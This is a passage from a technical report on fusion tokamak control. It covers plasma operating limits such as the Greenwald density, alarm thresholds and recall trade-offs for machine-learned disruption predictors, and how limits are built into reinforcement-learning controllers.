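| It gives the command when it shouldn't | Density crosses the limit |
| It gives the command too early or too late | Gas arrives after the plasma current has begun to fall, when the plasma tolerates less density |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | Density undershoots or overshoots its target |

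The plasma can exceed the density limit (third row) without any fault. This can happen when two controllers both work as planned, one lowering the plasma current at the end of a pulse while the other holds the density steady. Rea lists this among the constraints on ending a pulse, noting that a falling current makes the problem worse and that density is slow to fall with it.

STPA looks well suited to learned controllers, which can issue a harmful command even when their hardware and code work correctly. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) uses it on the Loviisa fission plant in Finland. A plasma controller would raise different questions because it issues commands far faster than a fission plant's operators do.

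All these methods produce a list of things to prevent. They can establish that the plasma density must not get too high, but the numerical limit has to come from theory, tests or operating records.

### The main limits of a tokamak

| Limit | Usual form | Main source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Below n_G = I_p/(πa²) | Operating experience |
| Pressure | Normalised beta below about 2.8 | Stability calculations, supported by experiments |
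| Edge safety factor | Above 2 | Stability theory and experience |
| Vertical stability | Growth slow enough for the coils to counter | Plasma physics and equipment together |
| Coil current and force | Below the rated values | Equipment rating |
| Wall heat load | Below a set heat flux for a set time | Equipment rating |

In 1988, Martin Greenwald and colleagues published a limit on plasma density, now called the Greenwald limit: n_G = I_p/(πa²). Here I_p is the plasma current in millions of amperes, a is the minor radius (half the width of the plasma's cross-section) in metres, and n_G is the density limit in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. For ITER, with a current of 15 million amperes and a minor radius of 2 metres, the limit is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. According to *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2026), it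 began as an approximate upper bound on the densities at which tokamaks had operated and was not meant to predict instability precisely.

**Pressure.** Beta (β) is the average plasma pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field, B²/(2μ₀). A larger current lets the plasma hold more pressure, so physicists use a normalised version, β_N = βaB/I_p, where β is in per cent, a is the minor radius in metres, B is the field in teslas and I_p is the plasma current in millions of amperes. Francis Troyon and colleagues in Lausanne calculated in the 1980s that plasmas become unstable at a β_N of about 2.8. With a current of 1 million amperes, a minor radius of 0.6 metres and a field of 2 teslas, the limit on β is about 2.3 per cent. *On the size of tokamak fusion power plants* explains that designers care so much about this limit because fusion power rises with the square of β, so the limit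 effectively caps the power available from a given magnetic field.

The β_N limit varies around 2.8 depending on how pressure and current are distributed in the plasma and on the distance to a conducting wall, and DIII-D has run above 2.8. In *Integration of full divertor detachment with improved core confinement*, the DIII-D team warns that when confinement improves during a pulse, constant heating can quickly drive β_N up toward the limit. Their control system therefore adjusted the beam power to hold β_N at a preset value.

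**Edge safety factor.** The safety factor q counts how many times a magnetic field line goes round the ring the long way for each time it goes round the short way. When q at the edge falls to 2, a helical distortion of the whole plasma fits the field lines there and can grow rapidly. An approximate formula is

q ≈ (2πa²B / μ₀I_pR) × (1 + κ²)/2,

where R is the radius of the ring and κ is the height of the plasma's cross-section divided by its width. With R = 1.7 metres, κ = 1.7 and the values used above, q is about 4.1. Doubling the current would double the Greenwald density, but it would also bring q down to about 2.06. An engineer who relaxes one limit by changing the current has to recalculate the others.

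**Vertical stability.** If uncorrected, a small vertical displacement of the plasma grows roughly as e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. If the sensors and power supplies take 2 milliseconds to respond, a growth rate of 200 per second increases the displacement by a factor of 1.5 in that time, which the coils may well be able to reverse. At 1,000 per second, it grows more than sevenfold. The permissible growth rate therefore depends on the machine's coils and power supplies, and a slower amplifier would lower it even if the plasma stayed the same. Adishchev and colleagues use the current in the coil inside the vessel as a proxy for vertical stability, since a less stable plasma takes more current to control.

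The coils in the EAST model are rated for 12,500 amperes. In three example runs, the largest coil current ranged from 10,400 to 11,100 amperes. A current rating does not fully cover the force on a coil, because that force also depends on the magnetic field from the plasma and the other coils. The supports between two coils can be overloaded even when every coil is within its rating, so engineers have to calculate forces from all the currents together.

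**Wall heat load.** A limit on heat flux must specify how long the flux lasts. When a short burst hits a thick surface, the temperature rise is proportional to the heat flux times the square root of the time, so doubling the flux cuts the allowed time to a quarter. The wall's heat tolerance can also restrict other equipment. For STEP, Britain's planned prototype power plant, *Plasma burn* predicts that the heat tolerance of the inner wall will restrict microwave heating early in the pulse, when the plasma is still in contact with that wall.

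The source of a limit determines what evidence could justify changing it. An equipment rating usually includes the manufacturer's margin, and it changes when somebody tests or replaces the equipment. A calculated stability limit may change with the plasma's shape, and a limit based on experience may change whenever an experiment operates under new conditions.

Some numerical limits are design choices. Adishchev and colleagues end a simulated run if the gap between the highest and lowest solenoid currents grows by more than 9,500 amperes. They call this an engineering criterion, but they added it to make the controller use the solenoid to drive the plasma current rather than to shape the plasma. Someone who mistook it for a hardware rating might insist on keeping it long after it had stopped being useful.

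### A worked density limit

A plasma with a current of 1 million amperes and a minor radius of 0.6 metres has a Greenwald density of 1/(π × 0.36) × 10²⁰, or about 0.88 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre. If operators allow 80 per cent of that, the highest permitted density is about 0.71 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre.

The controller has to act before the density gets there. Suppose the density is rising by 0.2 × 10²⁰ a second and takes 150 milliseconds to respond to a command. It will rise by a further 0.03 × 10²⁰ in that time. Suppose also that the sensor may read 10 per cent low. The reading at which the controller must act is then

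n_act = (1 − e)(0.8 n_G − rτ),

where e is the sensor error, r the rate of rise and τ the delay.

| Included in the calculation | Density, 10²⁰ per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Greenwald density | 0.88 |
| 80 per cent of it | 0.71 |
| Rise during the delay | 0.68 |
| Sensor error | 0.61 |
| Plasma current falling by 0.5 million amperes a second | 0.56 |

The last row accounts for the limit falling during the delay. In this example, the controller has to act when the plasma density reaches 64 per cent of the initial Greenwald density to keep it below 80 per cent of the Greenwald density at the time.

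Faster software would do little to reduce the delay. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the DIII-D interferometer measures density every millisecond, and the machine-learning framework has a target cycle of 5 to 50 milliseconds. The plasma's slow response to gas would probably account for most of the remaining delay.

A 10 per cent error in measured density is realistic. *Disentangling Core and Edge Mechanisms of the Density Limit in DIII-D* (2025) reports a plasma whose density was 1.8 times the Greenwald value according to one instrument and 2.0 times according to another. Both instruments were working, but the second one's beam also passed through dense plasma outside the confined region. A team that set its limit with one instrument and enforced it with the other would shift the limit by about a tenth. Errors in the minor radius matter even more, because the formula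 squares it. If the control system underestimates the radius by 3 per cent, it overestimates the permitted density by about 6 per cent.

Whoever chooses the 80 per cent figure should record what the remaining 20 per cent is meant to cover. If it covers only uncertainty about where the plasma disrupts, sensor error and delay need their own allowance, as in the calculation above. If it was meant to cover every source of error, that calculation counts some of the errors twice.

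### Do experts know where the density limit is?

Reactor designers have often treated the Greenwald density as a firm limit, although experiments have gone well above it. *Steady State versus Pulsed Tokamak Reactors* (2020) takes it as the maximum density a plasma can have without major disruptions, and *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) states that tokamaks must stay below it to avoid them.

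Ding, Garofalo and colleagues (2024) kept the density of a plasma in the DIII-D tokamak above the Greenwald value for 2.2 seconds, about 24 times its energy confinement time (*A high-density and high-confinement tokamak plasma regime for fusion energy*). The line-averaged density was around 20 per cent above the Greenwald value, but the density near the edge was only about 0.7 times that value. They regard the Greenwald value as a limit on edge density and conclude that they did not violate it. Sauter and Yan (2025) reached nearly twice the Greenwald value on the same machine, using a plasma whose D-shaped cross-section faced the opposite way from usual (*Operation above the Greenwald density limit*). The density at the very edge again stayed slightly below the Greenwald value.

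Sauter and Yan found that the maximum density was about half as high when the plasma's own current was its only source of heat. In *Disentangling Core and Edge Mechanisms of the Density Limit in DIII-D*, plasmas with more than 4 megawatts of beam heating did not disrupt at their maximum density. Their density levelled off and stayed there until the heating ended.

*Density Limit Experiments and Core-localized Kinetic MHD Activities in HL-2A* (2026) describes two pulses on the HL-2A tokamak in Chengdu that spent more than half a second above the Greenwald value and peaked at 1.3 and 1.5 times it. The plasma current was falling in the pulse that peaked at 1.5, which lowered the limit and accounts for part of the high ratio. But the paper also reports minor disruptions at about 1.0 times the Greenwald value.

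EAST produced the most widely publicised result. *Increasing the density limit with ECRH-assisted Ohmic start-up on EAST* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports densities of 1.3 to 1.65 times the Greenwald value, compared with the usual 0.8 to 1.0. The team started the pulses with more gas and with microwave heating, which reduced the amount of material that the plasma knocked out of the wall. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *EAST Tokamak Experiments Exceed Plasma Density Limit* (2026) calls this "stable operation". But *Validation of plasma-wall self-organization theory by high density limits achieved on EAST* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the figures are the highest densities immediately before the plasma disrupted. These figures show that the density limit rose, but give little indication of how long a plasma could stay just below it.

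The ratio also depends on which current and radius go into the formula. The rounded values in the EAST papers, 250,000 amperes and 0.45 metres, give a Greenwald density of 0.39 × 10²⁰. The densities listed in the conference paper would then be only 1.2 to 1.4 times that limit.

The same settings on EAST did not give the same density limit, which is the experiment's most awkward finding for anyone setting a guardrail. Two pulses with identical heating and starting gas disrupted at densities of 4.8 and 5.5 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. The researchers attribute the difference to the wall, which became cleaner between the two pulses. The Greenwald formula does not account for the wall. In their reference pulse, the density collapsed without any earlier magnetic activity, so a monitor that relied on magnetic signals would have given no advance warning.

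Experts know the danger and much of the physics behind it, but their threshold has been a rule of thumb. Maris and colleagues say real plasmas sometimes deviate from it by 50 per cent or more.

### Revising the limit with theory and data

Giacomin and colleagues derived a replacement for the Greenwald density limit by calculating when turbulence would flatten the pressure gradient at the plasma's edge. Their limit depends on plasma current and minor radius in nearly the same way as Greenwald's, which helps explain why the old formula worked so well. It also rises roughly with the square root of the heating power crossing the edge, so doubling the power raises the limit by about 39 per cent. For ITER, the new limit is 2.5 × 10²⁰, twice the Greenwald value.

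The new formula can also be stricter than the Greenwald limit. For Alcator C-Mod, a compact American machine with a very strong magnetic field, it gives about half the Greenwald value, close to the highest density the machine achieved. The formula also depends on the heat crossing the edge, which is hard to measure. Giacomin and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 20 per cent for the density and up to 50 per cent for the radiated power, which they need to calculate that heat. A controller's margin would have to allow for such errors.

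Maris and colleagues collected 325 density-limit events and 4,359 stable pulses from five tokamaks, and used a simple machine-learning method to search for the formula that best separated the two. The method first selected collisionality, a measure of how often particles at the edge collide as they move along the field. Adding β at the edge and the safety factor improved the separation, but adding further quantities, including two related to radiation, did not. Theorists had already predicted that the product of the first three quantities should mark the onset of strong turbulence, and this plain product did as well as the best formula the method found.

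When set to catch 95 per cent of the density-limit events, the Greenwald value raised a false alarm in 27.0 per cent of stable pulses and the new product in 16.6 per cent. At 90 per cent, the figures were 22.2 and 8.6 per cent. Applying the Greenwald formula to the edge density alone separated the pulses less well than the original, even though the DIII-D experiments seem to support this change. The new product does better because it includes the edge temperature, and a hot edge tolerates more density.

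ITER plans to operate at 0.85 times the Greenwald value, a level at which present machines have hit the density limit. But judged by the new product, its planned operating point is far from the conditions in which those machines reached the limit, because the plasma's edge should be very hot. Maris and colleagues urge caution about extrapolating to reactors. They also left out the start and end of each pulse, where the plasma changes quickly, so their study doesn't test the new limit while the current is falling during the shutdown.

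A more accurate limit may also depend on slower instruments. On DIII-D, fitted profiles of electron temperature and density arrive only every 20 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to adjust the gas. Operators could keep a simple density limit as a backup in case the temperature measurement fails.

Researchers at DIII-D have tested a learned density-limit measure in real time. Rea shows a pair of pulses in which the plasma reached the density limit with the controller off and remained stable with it on. The controller's goal was to keep the plasma away from the boundary while staying as close as possible to the experimenters' original targets. This result shows that the method can work, but one pair of pulses is not enough to estimate how often it does.

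### What a wrong margin costs

If the margin is too narrow, the plasma disrupts more often. Rea gives a target of disruptions in fewer than 1 per cent of pulses for the next generation of machines. To meet it, operators can rarely cross the boundary to find out where it is.

A wide margin reduces fusion power, which rises with the square of the density at a given temperature. A plasma at 80 per cent of the Greenwald density produces 64 per cent of the power it would at the full Greenwald density, and one held at the worked example's 0.61 × 10²⁰ produces about 48 per cent. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* adds that a power plant at low density must run hotter than the optimum, which requires better confinement. ITER could not run at its planned density under an 80 per cent limit, and Ding and colleagues cite power-plant designs that need 1.0 to 1.3 times the Greenwald value.

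Density can also be too low. *Steady State versus Pulsed Tokamak Reactors* describes a minimum density for entering the high-confinement mode, in which the plasma holds its heat much better, and says designers add a safety margin at both ends of the density range. If each specialist adds a little extra, the two margins can meet and leave no permitted density.

A cautious limit also triggers more interventions. A false alarm does little harm if it merely closes a gas valve, but one that ends the pulse brings the shutdown risks that Boozer describes. Setting two limits therefore makes sense, an inner one at which the controller gently corrects the plasma and an outer one at which the protection system takes over.

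### Who owns which limit

The engineers, physics operators and experimentalists in the control room each know some of these limits. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* gives the example of a physics operator telling an experimentalist that a plasma scenario cannot be achieved.

This division suggests who should have the final say on each number. Engineers are best placed to set limits on coil currents, forces and wall heat loads because they know the equipment's construction and history. Physics operators know how the machine has behaved near its density, pressure and stability limits. Experimentalists choose the targets and may want stricter bounds to keep an experiment clean, but they have the strongest motive to loosen a limit.

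A team can sometimes trade one limit against another. The EAST team wanted to exceed the usual density with a new way of starting the plasma, and expected disruptions. The experiment could go ahead because the team ran at a relatively low current, so that a disruption would do less harm to the machine.

The developers of an AI controller usually work on the experimentalists' side, but they have to write everyone's limits into their simulator and software. They may tighten another group's limit, but they should need that group's agreement to loosen it. They also need to know when a limit changes. If an engineer lowers a coil's rating after a fault, a controller trained with the old rating may keep commanding currents the coil can no longer carry.

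## Setting alarm thresholds for machine-learned predictors

A plasma can approach a disruption while its density, pressure and edge safety factor are each within their limits, because the danger often comes from their combination. Machine-learned predictors combine many measurements into one number, usually the probability that something will go wrong soon. Experts have to decide how high that number can rise before the control system acts.

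### From a probability to an action

A predictor becomes a guardrail once engineers have chosen its inputs, its output, an alarm threshold and the action an alarm triggers. One example is the DIII-D disruption predictor that set off a fast shutdown. According to Rea, it is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify the plasma as safe or unsafe, and it has also triggered gas injection and microwave heating.

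In March 2026, researchers tried a gentler response. They calculated which inputs were raising the predicted risk, and a conventional controller adjusted the neutral beams and gas accordingly. They were still analysing the data in June. The calculation uses SHAP, a method that *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) explains. SHAP divides the difference between the current prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. The result shows which inputs the model relied on, but these may not be what is destabilising the plasma. Correcting an input that is only correlated with the danger would lower the predicted risk without making a disruption less likely.

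Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2020), in *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation*, list what a predictor has to provide before a controller can use it. They present the list as personal views, not ITER policy. A predictor should forecast a specific event, such as a tearing mode or a loss of vertical control, because many different failures end in disruption and each needs its own remedy. It should output a continuous measure of risk, run in real time, and leave enough time for a particular action. It also has to be ready to work on ITER before ITER begins operating.

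Vertical stability is one example. The controller estimates the largest displacement from which the coils could still bring the plasma back. If that distance falls below a warning value, the controller makes the plasma less elongated than intended. Below a smaller alarm value, it overrides most other goals and prepares for the plasma to hit the wall. The warning should come at least two seconds before the alarm, and the alarm at least two seconds before the vertical displacement. The displacement takes only milliseconds once it starts, so the controller has to get this lead time by monitoring the slow loss of control that precedes it.

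The controller returns to normal only when the distance rises above a separate, higher value. If the two values were the same, a measurement hovering around the threshold would repeatedly switch the response on and off. If the plasma is lost anyway, a protection system signals the central interlock to fire the pellets. The control software selects the injectors beforehand and updates the selection as the plasma's condition changes.

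### Recall, false alarms and warning time

Three figures describe how well an alarm works:

- Recall is the share of disruptions that the predictor catches.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless pulses in which it raises an alarm.
- Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the disruption.

Many papers report accuracy, the share of all pulses that the predictor classifies correctly. But a useless predictor can have high accuracy. If one pulse in ten disrupts, a predictor that never raises an alarm is 90 per cent accurate.

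An alarm that comes too late to act on should count as a miss. On ITER, the deadline depends on how long the pellet fragments take to arrive after activation. ITER gives a delay of about 12 milliseconds, while Jachmich and colleagues give about 17. If the software needs 1 millisecond to compute the risk, and the engineers require the alarm to persist for 5 milliseconds to rule out a bad reading, the risk has to cross the threshold 18 to 23 milliseconds before the thermal quench, without any margin. In a presentation on injection hardware, Baylor (2013) assumed 20 to 50 milliseconds of warning for ITER, the lower end of which would leave little or no time to spare.

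Computing time is a small part of the delay. In *ITER RTF Disruption Predictor*, Arranz ran a predictor of a type developed for the European tokamak JET inside ITER's real-time software. The target was 1 millisecond per calculation, and the average was about 40 microseconds. The slowest calculation in a four-hour run took 92 microseconds.

The pellets have to arrive before the thermal quench because most of their effects are needed then. Lehnen (2021), of the ITER Organization, lists both neon and hydrogen injections for that period. In the design that Lehnen (2023) presented, 24 injectors are for use before the quench and for treating runaway beams, and only three are for use after the quench, to control how the current decays. Pellets triggered by a late alarm could still reduce the forces on the vessel, but they would arrive too late to spread the heat.

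Average warning time is a poor measure of whether an alarm is useful. If half the alarms came 260 milliseconds ahead and half came 14 milliseconds ahead, the average would be 137 milliseconds, well above an 18-millisecond deadline, yet half the alarms would miss that deadline. Researchers should report recall at the deadline and state whether they measure warning time to the thermal quench or to the later collapse of the current.

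### Deriving the required values from costs

de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues (2016), in *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System*, call the trigger a "balanced decision" that control can no longer prevent a disruption. Simple arithmetic shows what has to balance. Let *p* be the probability that the plasma will disrupt, *M* the harm that timely action would avoid, and *F* the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives a threshold of

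p* = F / (F + M).

If a missed disruption does 50 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, the system should act when the probability of a disruption reaches about 2 per cent. If it does only four times as much, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. For the same reason, one predictor can have several thresholds. Adjusting a heating beam does little harm, so it makes sense at a low probability, while firing pellets ends the pulse and so should require a higher one.

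The harm from a disruption also depends on the plasma current. Early low-current pulses on ITER may be able to disrupt without melting anything, so operators could tolerate more missed disruptions in those pulses and set a higher alarm threshold. They would need to lower the threshold as the current rises.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the model gives a probability of 10 per cent, an event follows about one time in ten. Many classifiers produce scores that rank plasmas correctly by risk but are not calibrated. For these classifiers, experts have to replay old pulses at different thresholds and count the errors.

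Loarte, de Vries and colleagues (2025) set out ITER's current published needs in *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities to support the new baseline ITER Research Plan*. They call reliable predictors "essential for the practical implementation of disruption mitigation" and want ones that work across tokamaks with minimum retraining. ITER needs these from the start of research operation. For detection, which comes later in the sequence, they want enough notice to soften the thermal quench if possible, or at least to limit the harm from the current quench and runaway electrons. Their entries on detection and prediction set no figures for recall or false alarms.

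The document does describe how to obtain such a figure. Experimenters would measure the heat, forces and runaway beams from unmitigated disruptions so that ITER can set an "operational disruption budget". If the budget allows *B* unmitigated disruptions in *N* pulses, and a fraction *d* of pulses disrupt, recall must be at least 1 − *B*/(*Nd*). According to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques*, ITER requires fewer than 5 per cent of pulses to disrupt at its full current of 15 million amperes. At 5 per cent, 1,000 pulses would include 50 disruptions, so a hypothetical budget of one unmitigated disruption per 1,000 pulses would require 98 per cent recall. If the pellets worked only 99 times in 100, recall would have to be about 99 per cent.

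That calculation depends heavily on how often the plasma disrupts. The same paper reports that the disruption rate reached 80 per cent in JET's version of ITER's baseline scenario. At that rate, the same budget would require the predictor to catch 799 of 800 disruptions. An alternative to improving the alarm is therefore to improve routine control so that fewer disruptions occur. Humphreys and colleagues report that experience and improved control cut disruptions in one type of DIII-D plasma from 10–15 per cent of pulses to below 1–2 per cent between 1997 and 2009.

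### A thousand pulses

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New AI Advances Boost Safety and Performance in Fusion Reactors* (2025) reports a predictor for EAST that predicted 94 per cent of disruptions, on average 137 milliseconds in advance. It targets locked modes, which are tearing-mode islands that have stopped rotating with the plasma. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Interpretability analysis and real-time prediction of locked mode-induced disruptions in EAST*. The model consists of decision trees, so a physicist can see which signals led to an alarm.

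The academy's statement gives no false alarm rate, so this example assumes 5 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 pulses would disrupt, the predictor catches 94 and misses 6. It also stops 45 of the 900 harmless pulses, so 45 of its 139 alarms, or about a third, are false.

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed events. The table shows how this might look for an invented predictor whose results at the middle threshold match the example.

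| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Missed | Stopped needlessly | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 1% | 19 | 9 | 10% |
| Middle | 94% | 5% | 6 | 45 | 32% |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 1 | 180 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle prevents 13 misses and adds 36 needless shutdowns, which is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about three needless shutdowns. Lowering it from middle to low prevents only five more misses and adds 135 needless shutdowns, so a miss would have to be worse than 27 of them. For a small tokamak that disrupts harmlessly, the high threshold may well be best. The owner of a machine with a wall that can melt might choose the low one, even though most alarms would then be false.

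The share of false alarms also depends on how often plasmas disrupt. Here is the middle setting again with different disruption rates:

| Pulses that would disrupt | Caught | Missed | Stopped needlessly | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 395 | 25 | 29 | 7% |
| 10% | 94 | 6 | 45 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 50 | 84% |

The top row uses the rate in *Statistical analysis of locked mode induced disruption in EAST*, where about 42 per cent of the pulses with a locked mode ended in a disruption. The bottom row is close to the rate that Rea considers necessary for the next generation of machines. On a machine that rarely disrupts, even a good predictor would give five false alarms out of every six. Operators may be tempted to switch it off, although it still catches nine disruptions in ten.

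Longer pulses also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a predictor raises false alarms in 5 per cent of 10-second pulses, and that they occur at a constant rate. In a 500-second pulse, about the length ITER plans, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92 per cent. Real false alarms probably cluster in particular conditions, which would reduce that figure. Researchers who report a false alarm rate per pulse therefore need to state the pulse length for the rate to be useful for ITER. A rate per hour of plasma would be easier to transfer.

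### What recent predictors achieve

A learned model should at least outperform a simple rule. In data from JET's baseline scenario, *Explainable deep learning for the analysis of MHD activity in locked-mode disruptive pulses* found that a fixed threshold on the locked-mode signal predicted disruptions with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but often too late to avoid them. In such a case, the main benefit of machine learning would be earlier warning, so the project tried to recognise the magnetic activity that comes before a mode locks.

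*An interpretable disruption predictor on EAST using improved XGBoost and SHAP* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained and tested on 2,094 disruptive and 4,858 other pulses. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Using 16 signals as inputs, the model caught 96.7 per cent of disruptions at least 30 milliseconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 6.58 per cent. Reporting the share caught by a set time is more useful than reporting an average warning time, since 30 milliseconds would meet the pellet deadline calculated above. In the example of 1,000 pulses, the model would miss about 3 disruptions and stop 59 harmless pulses.

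Some disruptions give less notice. *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (2026) describes a pulse in which impurities radiated away more and more of the plasma's energy. The predicted risk crossed the threshold about 16 milliseconds before the disruption. That would be too late for ITER's pellets by Jachmich and colleagues' figure, and would leave 4 milliseconds to spare by ITER's own figure. Plasmas in larger machines generally change more slowly, so the same kind of disruption might give more warning on ITER, but nobody can yet confirm this by experiment.

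*First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting and Associated Research* (Sabbagh, 2023) describes the team's DECAF software, which takes a different approach by using physics-based tests to identify the chain of events that leads to a disruption. On about 10,000 pulses, DECAF reached a recall above 91 per cent with about 9 per cent false positives. Sabbagh gives the goal for ITER as 98 per cent or more with few false positives. He also reports perfect forecasts in the first real-time experiments on the South Korean tokamak KSTAR, but these are weak evidence about rare misses.

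Results from stored data can also overstate a predictor's accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues, in *An interpretable, transferable and real-time disruption predictor in HL-2A based on deep learning*, report 96.1 per cent accuracy on recorded pulses but 89.0 per cent when the model ran live. The error rate nearly tripled, even on the machine that had supplied the training data. A threshold that experts chose from recorded data needs checking again with live signals before anyone connects it to an actuator.

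### Stepped thresholds for tearing modes on DIII-D

The tearing-mode predictor in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* is a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. To train an ordinary classifier, researchers have to label each moment of a pulse as safe or dangerous. They might label the last 300 milliseconds before a tearing mode dangerous and everything earlier safe, though the plasma hardly changes at that cutoff.

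Survival models avoid this arbitrary line. Medical statisticians use them to study patients, some of whom are still alive when the study ends. The statisticians don't know how long those patients will live, but the model can use the fact that they survived at least until then. Likewise, if a pulse ends on schedule without a tearing mode, the model can use the fact that the plasma went at least that long without one.

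The model outputs a curve *S*(*t*), the probability that the plasma will still be free of tearing modes after a time *t*. The risk within a chosen period *H*, called the horizon, is 1 − *S*(*H*). If tearing modes would start at a constant rate of 0.5 per second in the present conditions, the risk is 9.5 per cent over the next 200 milliseconds and 22 per cent over the next 500. The same plasma is therefore below a 10 per cent threshold at the shorter horizon but above a 20 per cent threshold at the longer one. A threshold is meaningful only for a specific horizon, and anyone who changes the horizon has to reset the threshold.

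The DIII-D model uses profiles of temperature, density and other quantities across the plasma, the power of the beams and microwaves, and several values from the reconstruction of the plasma's shape. Users choose how far ahead it predicts. A filter smooths the predicted probability so that one bad reading can't redirect the equipment.

The actuators are gyrotrons, the microwave sources, which normally drive off-centre current in the plasma. When the predicted risk rises above 10 per cent, one gyrotron switches to the surface where the safety factor *q* equals 2, a place where tearing modes tend to form. At 20 per cent a second one joins it, and others can follow at higher values. Unlike the reinforcement-learning controller for the same instability, this system chooses its actions by a rule that a person wrote and can read.

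The paper gives these thresholds as an example and doesn't derive them from the harm each kind of error would do. By the formula above, 10 per cent would be right if a tearing mode did nine times as much harm as redirecting one gyrotron needlessly. That ratio seems low, since a tearing mode can end the pulse and a redirected gyrotron only makes the current profile a little worse. The stepped design also limits the harm from a false alarm, because a brief rise to 12 per cent redirects only one gyrotron.

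The model runs in 0.6 milliseconds, but moving the mirrors that aim the microwaves takes about 100 milliseconds, and the filter adds a further delay. If a tearing mode gives about 200 milliseconds of warning, as Chen and colleagues found, roughly half of that time passes before the microwaves reach the right place. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would leave even less time, because the predicted risk would take longer to reach the threshold.

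### Predicting disruptions on a new machine

Most of these models learned from hundreds or thousands of disruptions. Existing machines can supply that many. Rea lists data from about 75,000 pulses on DIII-D and 40,000 on EAST in a shared research tool. ITER can't tolerate that many disruptions at full power. It will raise loads step by step, and Lehnen (2013) warned that at each step operators would lack statistics about the next one. Harmless disruptions at low current could supply some examples, but a model trained on those would still have to extrapolate to high-current plasmas.

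One way to prepare a model for a new machine is to use inputs that mean the same thing on every machine. A density in particles per cubic metre may be safe on one tokamak and dangerous on another, so researchers use ratios, relative positions and patterns that physics links to instability. *Decoding the Causes of High Density Disruption Through interpretable Machine Learning* applies this to J-TEXT, a tokamak in Wuhan. The researchers used physical signs of instability, including uneven radiation and density fluctuations, instead of quantities from empirical formulas such as Greenwald's. The model classified 96.0 per cent of test pulses correctly. The most informative signals were density asymmetry and fluctuations about two-thirds of the way out from the centre of the plasma, which would have the same meaning on a machine of any size.

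Even well-chosen inputs may have different typical values on different machines. Domain adaptation, the other method in *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction*, transforms the data so that the statistics of the old and new machines match more closely. One danger is that this could hide real differences, such as the new machine's plasmas being closer to instability.

Engineers can also combine a little data from the new machine with a lot from older ones. Yang and colleagues prepared a predictor for HL-2M, a new tokamak in Chengdu, using 44 of its own pulses and data from HL-2A and J-TEXT. That is far fewer pulses than the thousands in the EAST study. But on ITER, even a few dozen pulses would have to include some disruptions for the model to learn what they look like there.

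Physics-based event chains such as DECAF's are another way to set alarm thresholds, because a loss of vertical control follows the same laws on every tokamak. Sabbagh's team has analysed data from at least seven devices. The thresholds may still need adjusting for each machine's coils, sensors and wall.

Wall material may be the hardest difference between machines to allow for. JET had a high disruption rate in the baseline scenario with a metal wall like the one then planned for ITER. A model trained only on carbon-walled machines would have had few examples of the failures that metal impurities cause. Rea lists data shifts among the field's open problems and recommends continuously checking and updating models, even where researchers understand the physics.

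A model's threshold needs to be checked again after each update, and ITER would have few disruptions to check it with. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that recall is above 98 per cent would require a predictor to catch about 150 disruptions in a row. At a disruption rate of 1 per cent, that would take about 15,000 pulses. ITER's operators will have to rely largely on evidence from other machines, and should set the first thresholds low enough to allow for a predictor that may transfer badly to ITER.

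## Training a controller to respect the limits

A controller trained by reinforcement learning uses measurements to set voltages up to 10,000 times a second. People write the rules for responding to a predictor's alarm, but nobody writes the rule that connects this controller's measurements to its voltages, so its designers have to build the operating limits into the training.

### Where a limit can enter training

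The simplest limit to impose is an action bound, which restricts the commands a controller can give. On the HL-3 tokamak (formerly HL-2M), software cuts back any coil voltage command that changes by more than 20 volts per millisecond, according to *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024). Engineers can run the same few lines of code on the machine, so the bound can stay in place after training. But it restricts only the commands, and a series of permitted voltages can still push the plasma into the wall.

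A termination condition ends the training episode when the simulated plasma crosses a limit. The controller loses the reward it would have collected in the remaining time, and designers often subtract a penalty as well. This deters violations only if continuing yields more total reward than stopping. If most steps earned a negative reward, training would favour controllers that crashed the plasma quickly.

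A penalty term lowers the reward as a quantity approaches its limit, or when the controller does something the hardware can't support. HL-3's power supplies allow the current in a coil to cross zero only once, so the designers penalised commands that made the simulated current cross zero repeatedly.

Designers can also state a limit as an explicit constraint that caps the average violation. The training algorithm then sets the size of the penalty.

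Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, point out that the reward is no longer computed once the controller is running on the machine. The trained network has no list of limits to check its commands against, so it relies only on the tendencies it learned in training.

| Form of the limit | Effect during training | What remains on the machine |
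|---|---|---|
| Action bound | Software clips the command | The same clipping, if engineers install it |
| Termination condition | The episode ends, often with a penalty | A learned tendency |
| Reward term | The reward falls near the limit | A learned tendency |
| Explicit constraint | The penalty rises until average violations are low enough | A learned tendency |

### The TCV controller of 2022

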